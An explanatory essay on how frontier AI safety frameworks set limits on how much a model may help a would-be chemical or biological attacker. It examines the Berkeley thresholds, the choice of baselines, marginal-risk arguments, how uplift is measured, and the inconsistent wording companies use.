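# Intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI: how much help to an attacker is too much

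## Why a limit on help to attackers is wanted, and the terms it uses

An intolerable-risk threshold for artificial intelligence is a limit, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer should not build or release a model without first reducing the danger it poses. One danger is misuse. For example, a person who could not carry out a chemical or biological attack alone might manage one with a model's help. A threshold for misuse has to specify how much a model may lower the barriers to an attack before the risk becomes intolerable.

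Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley took up that question in a draft of November 2024. They answered it more fully in February 2025, when *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed limits for several kinds of risk. A limit of zero help would rule out nearly every useful model, because a model that explains chemistry to a student explains it to anybody who asks, as textbooks and search engines already do. Raman and colleagues argue that policy has to work before harms this large occur, so the limit can't wait for an attack to show where it should be. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce.

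There are also practical reasons to settle the limit early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that protections against the gravest misuse can be expensive and take months to put in place. Without a limit agreed beforehand, decisions about these protections tend to become ad hoc. Competition makes this worse. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe how a company with a weak or uncheckable limit can claim to meet the same safety commitments as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to loosen their own limits.

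### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as nerve agents and atomic bombs.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search. Suppose experts give an average of 30 points out of 100 to plans that novices write with internet search alone, and 42 points to plans that similar novices write with search and a model. The uplift is 12 points. "Lowering of barriers" describes the same effect as a reduction in the skill, time, money or knowledge that an attacker needs.

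Safeguards are measures that stop users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or run a classifier, a separate program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Uplift can be much larger with safeguards off than with them on, so a threshold is ambiguous unless its definition specifies which case it applies to.

Thresholds come in several types. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. For example, a rule might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers can count operations easily, and models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so it recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer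 study.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. The Forum's example is a system able to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most company safety policies use them because testers can examine a model directly. But testing the model leaves out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who has access and what defences are in place.

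A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and size of harm. A hypothetical example is a chance of no more than one in 10,000 per year that the model contributes to an attack with over 1,000 deaths. Aviation regulators set a similar limit on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can calculate that probability from long records of accidents and failures, but AI has no comparable records.

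Researchers disagree about which type of threshold to prefer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call risk thresholds the more direct approach because people ultimately care about the amount of risk. Raman and colleagues accept the principle but doubt the estimates. They write that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator needs a single cutoff. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, which critics heavily contested despite its wide range. The two positions are closer than they look, since Anterola and colleagues, who follow Koessler's method, use risk estimates to help decide where to set a capability threshold, but not as the sole basis for deciding whether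 a company may release a model.

A limit on uplift is a capability threshold based on what people achieve with the model's help. Testing this is closer to a real attack than giving the model a written exam, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

### Where the demand came from

Much of the later discussion draws on the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with both civilian and dangerous uses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical part of the definition, which covers models "trained on broad data" that contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training) and apply across many contexts. The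 models also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

The order did not specify how much easier counts as "substantially" easier, or what baseline to compare against. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, before any official had to settle either point in a dispute over a particular model.

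The demand for an explicit limit came from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the second in a series of international meetings. Sixteen companies there signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

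Under the promise, each company is to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds. It may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company chooses its own thresholds and may define them by capability, estimated risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that somebody can check whether a breach has occurred.

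The commitments are voluntary. In the UK Government press release that announced them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

The next day, ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the European Union made a similar promise by signing the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier models would be severe without appropriate mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. China took part in the day's discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe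 AI risks*, but is not among the signatories listed there.

The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" who want to develop, make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is narrower than the American definition because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and because it concerns groups and individuals acting outside any state, whereas the executive order referred to non-experts. Like "substantially", "meaningfully" doesn't specify how much help counts, so two testers could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether its help was meaningful.

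### The Berkeley draft and report

Researchers at Berkeley tried to fill that gap before the French summit. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity held a roundtable on campus on 12 November 2024 and published the draft, "Toward Thresholds for Intolerable Risks Posed by Frontier AI Models", the same month, with Anthony Barrett as first author. It gathered criticism at a virtual workshop on 16 December. People from universities, companies, civil society and government took part across the two meetings, though they do not necessarily endorse the result. The final report, by Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour, Evan Murphy, Krystal Jackson and Jessica Newman, came out in February 2025.

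Its threshold for CBRN weapons rests on three levels of help:

- **Detectable:** uplift that a good test can pick up but that is too small to count as intolerable.
- **Substantial:** uplift clearly above the detectable level, and the point at which the authors place the limit for CBRN weapons.
- **Severe:** uplift that brings a non-expert to about the performance of a human expert.

The gap between the "substantial" and "severe" levels is a deliberate margin of safety, and the paper gives numerical tests for the levels so that evaluators can apply them.

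The middle level, "substantial", echoes the executive order, but Raman and colleagues expressly decline to give a legal analysis of the word and define it simply as greater than detectable. Anthropic had used nearly the same words, "substantial lowering of barriers", for help that takes a non-expert to expert level, which the Berkeley scheme classes as severe. The Seoul signatories use "severe" to describe the gravity of the harm, whereas the Berkeley scheme uses it for the amount of help. A model could therefore give only detectable help towards an attack whose consequences would be severe in the Seoul sense.

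The report has a wider scope than the draft, which dealt with capabilities that malicious users might exploit. It covers eight categories: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Its definition of intolerable risk therefore includes severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality and the economy, as well as unwelcome changes to a society's values. The report attributes the change to the workshops and to the second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It concludes from both that the most likely serious harms would build up gradually, as AI systems spread through critical fields and discriminated against people or displaced workers on a large scale. It warns that a focus on spectacular misuse would leave companies unaccountable for these other harms.

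The wider scope answers a fair complaint, but it makes the limits less precise. The three levels measure help to a person who is attempting something, so they don't fit large-scale discrimination or unemployment, which involve no attacker. The paper acknowledges that different risks call for different treatment. Where uplift studies are feasible, as for CBRN weapons, it says strict capability thresholds could justify halting development or deployment. For misinformation, it suggests weighing estimates of risk together with a model's tendencies, and perhaps restricting particular uses. The most exact answer to the draft's original question is therefore in the case study on CBRN weapons, where a regulator would look for a testable limit on help to attackers.

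### What governments have agreed since

The French summit in February 2025 did not produce the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped for. That August, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper written partly by staff of the OECD's AI policy unit, still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. When the Berkeley group returned to the subject in January 2026, Jackson and colleagues measured progress against the goal that ministers had set in Seoul and reported that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

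Work published after the next summit, held in India in February 2026, describes much the same position. Anterola and colleagues, writing in July, treat a common minimum as still to be built. The companies' limits differ in scope and wording, and many depend on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. For cyber attacks, OpenAI has two levels defined by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind has one defined by additional expected harm. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. The same model could reach OpenAI's lower level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

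In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace the history of thresholds from Seoul onwards. They list company frameworks, a civil-society campaign for international red lines, and new statutes, including laws in California and New York that define catastrophic harm in figures. They list no threshold that governments have agreed among themselves. They judge that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" correctly identify the concern about biological weapons but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

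## Choosing what to compare a model with, and on what scale

Uplift is a difference between two results, so its size depends on what people without the model are allowed to use instead. In the earlier example, novices' plans scored 30 points with internet search and 42 with search and a model. If similar novices score 40 with search and last year's model, the new model's uplift is 12 points over search alone but only 2 over search with last year's model. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the smaller one.

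### Baselines for novices and experts

Internet search is the usual baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, uses a definition of "human uplift study" in which the model is compared with existing tools, such as internet search. Raman and colleagues think search is a suitable baseline for novices, the relatively large group of possible attackers with little technical education. A novice without a model would realistically turn to the web.

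Because the web keeps changing, some developers compare a model with the resources available in a set year. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the company policies in force in May 2025. Anthropic's policy compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed these attackers had a basic scientific background, funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise. OpenAI's baseline was unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Amazon set no date and asked whether the model gave material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", a phrase that could cover any AI model free to download.

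Fixing the baseline at a given year prevents what the Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". If the baseline improves as models do, uplift can stay constant or even fall while the models' absolute capabilities become dangerous. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as time passes. Testers can't easily give a control group the web of 2023, since search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results. A 2023 baseline is also ambiguous, because GPT-4 was already available and the phrase "online resources" might or might not include it.

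Comparing a model with internet search alone would overstate how much it helps a trained microbiologist, who already has the textbooks. For skilled attackers, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the model's output with specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet. They also suggest testing whether the model makes laboratory automation and biological design tools (software for designing things such as proteins) easier to use. A fair test of that would give both groups the tools but only one group the model.

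Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the skill of the attacker chosen for the comparison. A model that explains standard laboratory methods may help a novice a great deal but an expert hardly at all, while one that operates a difficult design tool may help experts far more than novices. The Forum reports full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled attackers, although several companies also have thresholds for experts.

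### Marginal risk

Other AI models are the most disputed baseline. The case for using them grew out of a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Some researchers had warned that these models would help people to carry out scams, cyber attacks and biological attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that the warnings rarely showed how much the models added to dangers that already existed. They call this addition marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it:

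1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. One that writes phishing emails may add little risk if filters catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues used their steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people,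 because users could adapt open models to depict a particular victim and easily get round any built-in restrictions.

The framework is useful because it requires critics to say what they blame the model for. But it lets the analyst choose the reference point, such as older technology or closed models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle a release decision by itself, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. It also doesn't add up risk across releases, because an analyst who takes the present world as the baseline resets that baseline with every release.

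### How small increases add up

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable. They object to making it the only comparison, especially when a developer measures each open-weight release against its previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

For example, suppose novices with web search alone succeed at a test task 20% of the time, and five successive models each raise that rate by 8 percentage points. Under the Berkeley test, which the next section explains, a rise of 25 points is substantial help.

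| Release | Success rate | Rise over previous baseline | Rise over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 36% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 44% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 4 | 52% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 5 | 60% | 8 points | 40 points |

No release comes near the 25-point limit when the developer compares it with the previous one, but by the fifth release novices succeed three times as often as they did with search alone. If the developer keeps search alone as the baseline, the fourth release crosses the limit. A developer who honestly compares each release only with the previous one could continue for years without reaching the limit that would require it to stop.

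The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review, calls this the "boiling frog" problem. According to Jackson and colleagues, most company frameworks are vulnerable to it because they compare new models with existing AI. Readers often can't tell which comparison a company has made. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that exclude modern AI from those that include the available models that enable the most risk, and finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use.

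Competition adds another version of the problem. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes company policies that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies also count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. If two companies have equivalent models, either of which would raise novices' success by 30 points over search, each can say that its model adds nothing once the other's is available. If both release on that reasoning, attackers gain 30 points that appear in neither company's assessment.

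### When an equal model is already available

The reply to the Berkeley objection is that a model adds no risk if attackers can already get an equally good one for free. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a cautious version of this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote with the developer Z.AI. The framework treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Withholding such a model would do little to stop an attacker and would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits.

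The argument is strong when the existing model is open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises that nobody can recall released weights. Hosting sites can remove a model, which puts off casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The existing model therefore remains an alternative for attackers more or less permanently.

It is much weaker when the existing model is closed. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards or withdraw it altogether. Releasing an open model with the same capabilities permanently removes those options, so it can add risk without adding any capability. How much risk it adds depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer without checking this.

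Judging whether two models are "equal" is also difficult. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Many more people could use a smaller model with the same abilities. Attackers can also fine-tune an open model (train it further on material of their choice), so testers need to compare what the models can do after fine-tuning.

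OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how the choice of baseline affects the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a biology test of unwritten practical knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so the new release added little when measured against them. But the best models on the test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores can't show how much a novice would gain from using a model, because a written test doesn't measure uplift, but comparing the models only with each other would miss that gain entirely.

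Tse and colleagues try to allow for both concerns. They want the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This comparison alone would recreate the ratchet, because as the frontier advances, a model can fall well below it without becoming less capable. They therefore also include fixed red lines and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold.

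Both comparisons are worth making, because they inform different decisions. Comparing against a baseline without modern AI shows how much AI now helps attackers, and so whether the limit has been crossed. Comparing against available models shows what withholding this release would prevent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a misuse scenario without language models, using historical rates and past incidents, then calculates what the models add. If total uplift is high and the latest release adds almost nothing, blocking that release won't solve the problem, but governments still have reason to strengthen their defences.

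### Percentage points and multiples

Even with an agreed baseline, two evaluators can disagree about which increase in an attacker's success rate is more serious, depending on whether they compare ratios or percentage points. Suppose one model raises the rate from 2% to 6%, and another raises it from 40% to 65%. A rule based on ratios would treat the first increase as more serious, because the rate triples rather than growing by a factor of about 1.6. A rule based on percentage points would flag the second, which is a rise of 25 points rather than 4.

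Percentage points are the better measure of harm. Among 1,000 attempts, the rise from 2% to 6% produces 40 more successes and the rise from 40% to 65% produces 250 more. Koessler and colleagues make the same case with causes of death. Heart attacks kill so many more people than sharks do that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. Raman and colleagues also state their limits as absolute increases. The phrase "a 25% increase" is ambiguous, because from 20% it could mean a rise to 45% or to 25%.

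*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that regulators require a review when uplift ratios exceed a set value. A ratio can give an earlier warning than a percentage-point difference when success starts out rare. If three successive models each tripled the success rate, a rate of 2% would rise to 6%, then 18%, then 54%. The rises are 4, 12 and 36 points, so a 25-point rule applied to each step would not trigger until the third model. However, a ratio from a small trial is unreliable because it can depend on very few people. With 50 people in each group, 2% is one person and 6% is three.

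A limit set in percentage points works poorly for people whose success rate is already high. An expert who succeeds at a task 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points, so no model could push them past a 25-point limit. A test for experts needs a harder task or a different measure, such as the severity of the harm they could cause.

### One stage and the whole attack

An attack has several stages, and raising the chance of success at one stage is different from raising the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has four required stages, its overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. For example, if the stages succeed 50%, 50%, 50% and 4% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. The table shows what happens when a model improves different stages.

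| Success at the four stages | Largest rise at any stage | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 4% | none | 0.5% |
| 75%, 50%, 50%, 4% | 25 points | 0.75% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 29% | 25 points | 3.6% |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 24% | 20 points | 8.2% |

A rise of 25 percentage points at the easy opening stage adds only a quarter of a point to the overall success rate. The same rise at the hardest stage adds about 3.1 points, more than twelve times as much. Ratios, unlike points, carry through a chain of required stages. Raising a stage's success rate from 50% to 75% multiplies it by 1.5, and the whole attack becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

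This matters for the Berkeley threshold, which applies if a model gives enough help at "any relevant CBRN attack stage". Such a rule would flag a model that improves the opening stage by 25 points, even though the attack would still almost always fail. But it would miss a model that adds 20 points at every stage and so raises overall success about sixteenfold. The result also depends on how evaluators divide the attack. If they merge the first two stages, the model that improved the opening stage raises the merged stage's success rate from 25% to 37.5%. That is a gain of only 12.5 points, so the model no longer crosses the limit.

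Raman and colleagues answer the complaint about false alarms. They concede that giving novices knowledge about CBRN weapons might seem tolerable if their chance of using one were near zero, for instance because they couldn't obtain the materials. But without reliable estimates of that chance, they prefer a conservative limit. The example gives them some support, because help that hardly matters today could matter much more if an attacker found another way past the final obstacle. If the chance of passing that obstacle rose from 4% to 50%, the help at the opening stage would raise overall success from 6.25% to about 9.4%.

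In biology, for example, Anterola and colleagues find large uplift in obtaining information, but low and uncertain uplift across the whole chain from planning to attack. The Forum also notes that information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It says its members' shared threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

A single-stage rule makes most sense as an alarm of this sort. Regulators would have to define the stages before testing, so that nobody could avoid the limit by redrawing them. They should also require an estimate for the whole attack, even when no single stage crosses the limit, because modest help at every stage can be worse than a lot of help at one.

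## Drawing the lines between detectable, substantial and severe help

After fixing the baseline and the scale, evaluators still have to decide how large a rise matters. Raman and colleagues illustrate the detectable level with an example and tie the severe level to the performance of human experts. They give numerical tests for the substantial level because they set the limit there.

### Detectable help

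Raman and colleagues give a 10% increase in a single measure, such as the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, as an example of detectable help. Suppose novices' plans score an average of 40 points out of 100 for accuracy when they use internet search, and 50 when they also use a model. A good test could detect that difference, but Raman and colleagues would not call it intolerable. They give no lower bound for detectable help, and no single figure would suit every test, because larger trials can detect smaller effects.

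They also warn against treating every statistically significant rise as intolerable. A rise is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, whether or not the rise is important. Suppose 20% of 2,000 novices succeed at a task with search alone, and 23% of another 2,000 succeed with a model. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time, so the result is significant by the usual 5% standard. Now suppose a trial of a second model has only 50 people in each group, and the success rates are 20% and 36%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result is not significant. A ban on every significant rise would therefore block the first model, which added 3 points, but allow the second, which seemed to add 16.

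Such a rule would also reward careless testing, because developers decide how many people to recruit and how closely to measure the participants' work. If any detectable effect could block a release, a developer would do better commercially with a small, crude trial that found nothing. Raman and colleagues want developers to build tests sensitive enough to find small effects, and don't want to punish those who find them in good faith.

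They recommend treating even a small effect as a possible sign of other dangerous capabilities and as a reason to test more widely or in more depth. A model that adds 10 points to the accuracy of novices' plans might add far more at a stage of the attack the trial left out. Developers should also work on safeguards before the help becomes substantial.

### The tests for substantial help

Raman and colleagues' general definition of substantial help is only that it is more than detectable. Their one example of a merely detectable rise is 10%, so even a 12-point rise could be substantial. Under the more precise definition in their case study on CBRN weapons, a model gives substantial help, and poses an intolerable risk, if it meets any applicable test at any relevant stage of an attack.

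| Test | Results it applies to | Substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The probability that an attacker who attempts the attack succeeds | The probability rises by at least 25 percentage points |
| Plan quality | Ratings of an attack plan's accuracy, completeness or another key technical or operational dimension | The rating rises by at least 25 percentage points |
| Half-gap | Other ratings, compared with the level of human experts | Non-experts get at least halfway to expert level, and the rise is at least 10 percentage points |

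The success test measures the chance that an attack succeeds once someone attempts it, so a model that raises that chance from 5% to 30% meets the test whether one person or a thousand would try.

The plan-quality test needs a scale from 0% to 100%, or one that evaluators can convert to it. A scale from 1 to 10 spans nine points, so the limit on it is a rise of 2.25 points. The wording doesn't specify whether a large enough rise in one dimension counts as substantial help. If a model raises accuracy by 30 points and completeness by 10, an evaluator who scores each dimension separately will find substantial help, but one who averages them will get 20 points and find no substantial help.

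The two tests are not interchangeable, although both use the number 25. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, its accuracy rating is the probability that any given step is right, and errors at different steps are independent. Raising accuracy from 20% to 45% leaves the plan almost certain to fail, with a 0.03% chance that every step is right. Raising it from 70% to 95% increases that chance from about 3% to 60%. Raman and colleagues partly anticipate this by describing the ratings as progress towards a viable plan. But they don't say what score makes a plan viable, so a plan could rise 25 points and still be below that score, or the same rise could take it past.

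The half-gap test covers results in any other form. If novices take 40 hours to complete a laboratory exercise and experts take 10, a model that cuts the novices' time to 25 hours has closed half the gap. The 10-point minimum stops trivial effects from counting when novices and experts perform almost alike. If novices score 70 and experts 76, a rise of 3 points would close half the gap but would hardly matter. The minimum makes sense only on a percentage scale, so an evaluator who measures hours would have to decide before the trial what reduction in time is equivalent to 10 percentage points.

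The severe level is not fixed, because it depends on how well human experts do on the same task. Evaluators therefore have to test experts as well as novices to find it. They also have to choose the experts carefully, since a weak group would lower both the severe level and the halfway point beneath it.

### A worked example

Suppose novices with internet search succeed at one stage of an attack 20% of the time and human experts succeed 80% of the time. The gap between them is 60 percentage points.

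| Novices' success with the model | Rise over search | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | Detectable |
| 45% | 25 points | Substantial by the success test |
| 50% | 30 points | Substantial by the half-gap test |
| 80% | 60 points | Severe |

A steadily improving model would meet the success test first, at 45%. That is the limit here because the half-gap test applies only to results that are neither success probabilities nor plan ratings. An evaluator whose results came in another form but showed the same relative progress would not report substantial help until the equivalent of 50%.

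A model that raised novices' success rate to 38% would fall between the example of a detectable rise and the limit. Its help would not yet be substantial by the numerical tests, so the response would be closer testing and work on safeguards.

With a narrower gap between novices and experts, the tests come in a different order.

| Novices with search | Experts | Limit at 25 points | Limit at half the gap, minimum 10 points | Severe level |
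|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 45% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 55% | 55% | 80% |
| 40% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 76% | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The two limits coincide when the gap is 50 points, and a model reaches the half-gap limit first when the gap is smaller. If the gap is less than 25 points, a model can bring novices to expert level without raising their success by 25 points. Its help would then be severe without being substantial, which Raman and colleagues can't have intended, since they rank substantial help below severe help.

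Evaluators could avoid most of this problem by applying both limits to every result and acting on whichever the model reaches first. That would keep the levels in order unless experts outscored novices by less than 10 points on the task. Such a task is a poor measure of expertise, and evaluators should replace it with a harder one.

In the row with novices at 60% and experts at 80%, a rise from 60% to 70% would be intolerable under the half-gap test, yet a 10% increase is also the paper's example of help that is merely detectable. Both judgements can be reasonable, because 10 points is half of the distance to expertise in one case and may be a small part of it in another. Nobody can therefore dismiss a 10-point rise before finding out how experts perform. The half-gap test cannot be applied to attackers who are already experts, because they have no gap to close.

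### Anthropic's yellow and red lines

The 25-point figure came from Anthropic's May 2024 report on tests of its Claude 3 Opus model. According to Raman and colleagues, the report set a "yellow line" for CBRN weapons at a 25% absolute increase in accuracy, and a "red line" at help that lets a non-expert reach the level of a human expert. They provisionally place substantial help at roughly the yellow line and severe help at roughly the red line.

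Anthropic used the two lines for different purposes. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post from the same month, defined a red-line capability as one that would present too much risk under Anthropic's existing safety and security practices. A model that reached the red line would need stronger protections. In a discussion under the post, an Anthropic employee explained that yellow-line tests were easier to build and run. The company designed them so that a model that fell short of the yellow line would also fall short of the red line.

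If a model crossed the yellow line, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it either put the stronger protections in place or designed harder tests and showed that the model was still below the red line. The employee called the yellow line a buffer and said the company would ideally keep updating the yellow-line tests to stay ahead of its models until the protections were ready.

Anthropic treated a 25-point rise as a sign that a model needed harder tests, and Raman and colleagues made it the limit. Anthropic only needed a number low enough that a smaller rise would rule out expert-level help, so it didn't have to show that a 25-point rise was itself too dangerous. If a model raised the accuracy of novices' plans by 30 points, Anthropic could carry on if harder tests showed that novices were still far below experts. The model would still exceed the Berkeley threshold, which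 treats help well short of expert level as intolerable.

Raman and colleagues also apply the number more broadly. They describe Anthropic's line as a threshold for accuracy, but they apply 25 points to the probability of success and other qualities of a plan as well. They cite Meta's tests of its Llama 3 models as an example of rating the probability of success, which doesn't explain why the same number should suit that measurement.

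Anthropic did not regard the line as settled either. A reader commenting on the 2024 post quoted an informal estimate from the Claude 3 Opus report that the model had a roughly 30% chance of passing at least one CBRN yellow line after three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, without further pretraining. The same passage warned that the lines would probably change at the next policy update. The employee, who had contributed to the estimate, added that he had been unsure what the next set of lines would be. Anthropic's 2026 policy says the company cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

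### One word for several amounts of help

Anthropic applied the word "substantial" to its red line, so by its usage substantial help would start at 80% in the worked example. Under the Berkeley success test, it would start at 45%. Raman and colleagues take this difference as a sign that Anthropic tolerated more risk than they recommend. A company and a regulator could therefore both promise to stop at substantial help and still have limits 35 points apart.

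In March 2025, Anthropic applied the word to a different kind of attacker, adding a threshold for capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Such programmes presumably employ specialists already, so "substantially" must refer here to how much experts gain, not to raising a novice to expert level. Neither the red line nor the half-gap test measures what experts gain.

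Other adjectives have much the same problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which were stricter than those for its earlier models. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described these as protections for a system that could "substantially increase" what people with a basic scientific background can do with such weapons. The next month, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) said the same level was for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Neither description gives a reason to think that "significantly" means more or less help than "substantially".

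"Meaningful" is no easier to place. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which examines Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons, uses "significantly help" for novices and "meaningfully accelerate" for expert researchers. The ministers at Seoul used "meaningfully assist" for non-state actors of any skill. Speeding up an expert is a different effect from assisting someone who may know very little, even though both are described as meaningful. Amazon's "material uplift" adds a fourth adjective, and ordinary English doesn't settle whether material help is greater than meaningful help.

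"Significant" is also a confusing label because it has a technical meaning in statistics. In a footnote to their warning about statistical significance, Raman and colleagues describe a 10% increase as possibly detectable but less than "significant", where they evidently mean less than substantial. In a note to their table of recommended thresholds, they add to the confusion by suggesting expert ratings or a test of statistical significance to estimate increases in CBRN capabilities. A significance test can give good evidence that a model helps, but evaluators need an estimate of the size of the effect to find out whether it helps by 25 points.

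The Berkeley paper says that several terms are roughly equivalent to "substantial" but doesn't list them. A legislator who wrote "significant" or "material" into a statute therefore could not assume that the 25-point test applied. The numbers are the most useful part of the scheme, because evaluators who disagree about the adjective can still check whether a result rose by 25 points.

### Whether substantial help is intolerable

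Raman and colleagues contradict themselves on a central point. A footnote to their general guidance defines a "critical" level of risk as any substantial increase in capability or risk, and calls this level "distinctively lower than an intolerable level of risk". But in their CBRN case study, they treat the risk from a model that gives substantial help as intolerable. If both statements applied to the same model, a 25-point rise would be both below the intolerable level and at it.

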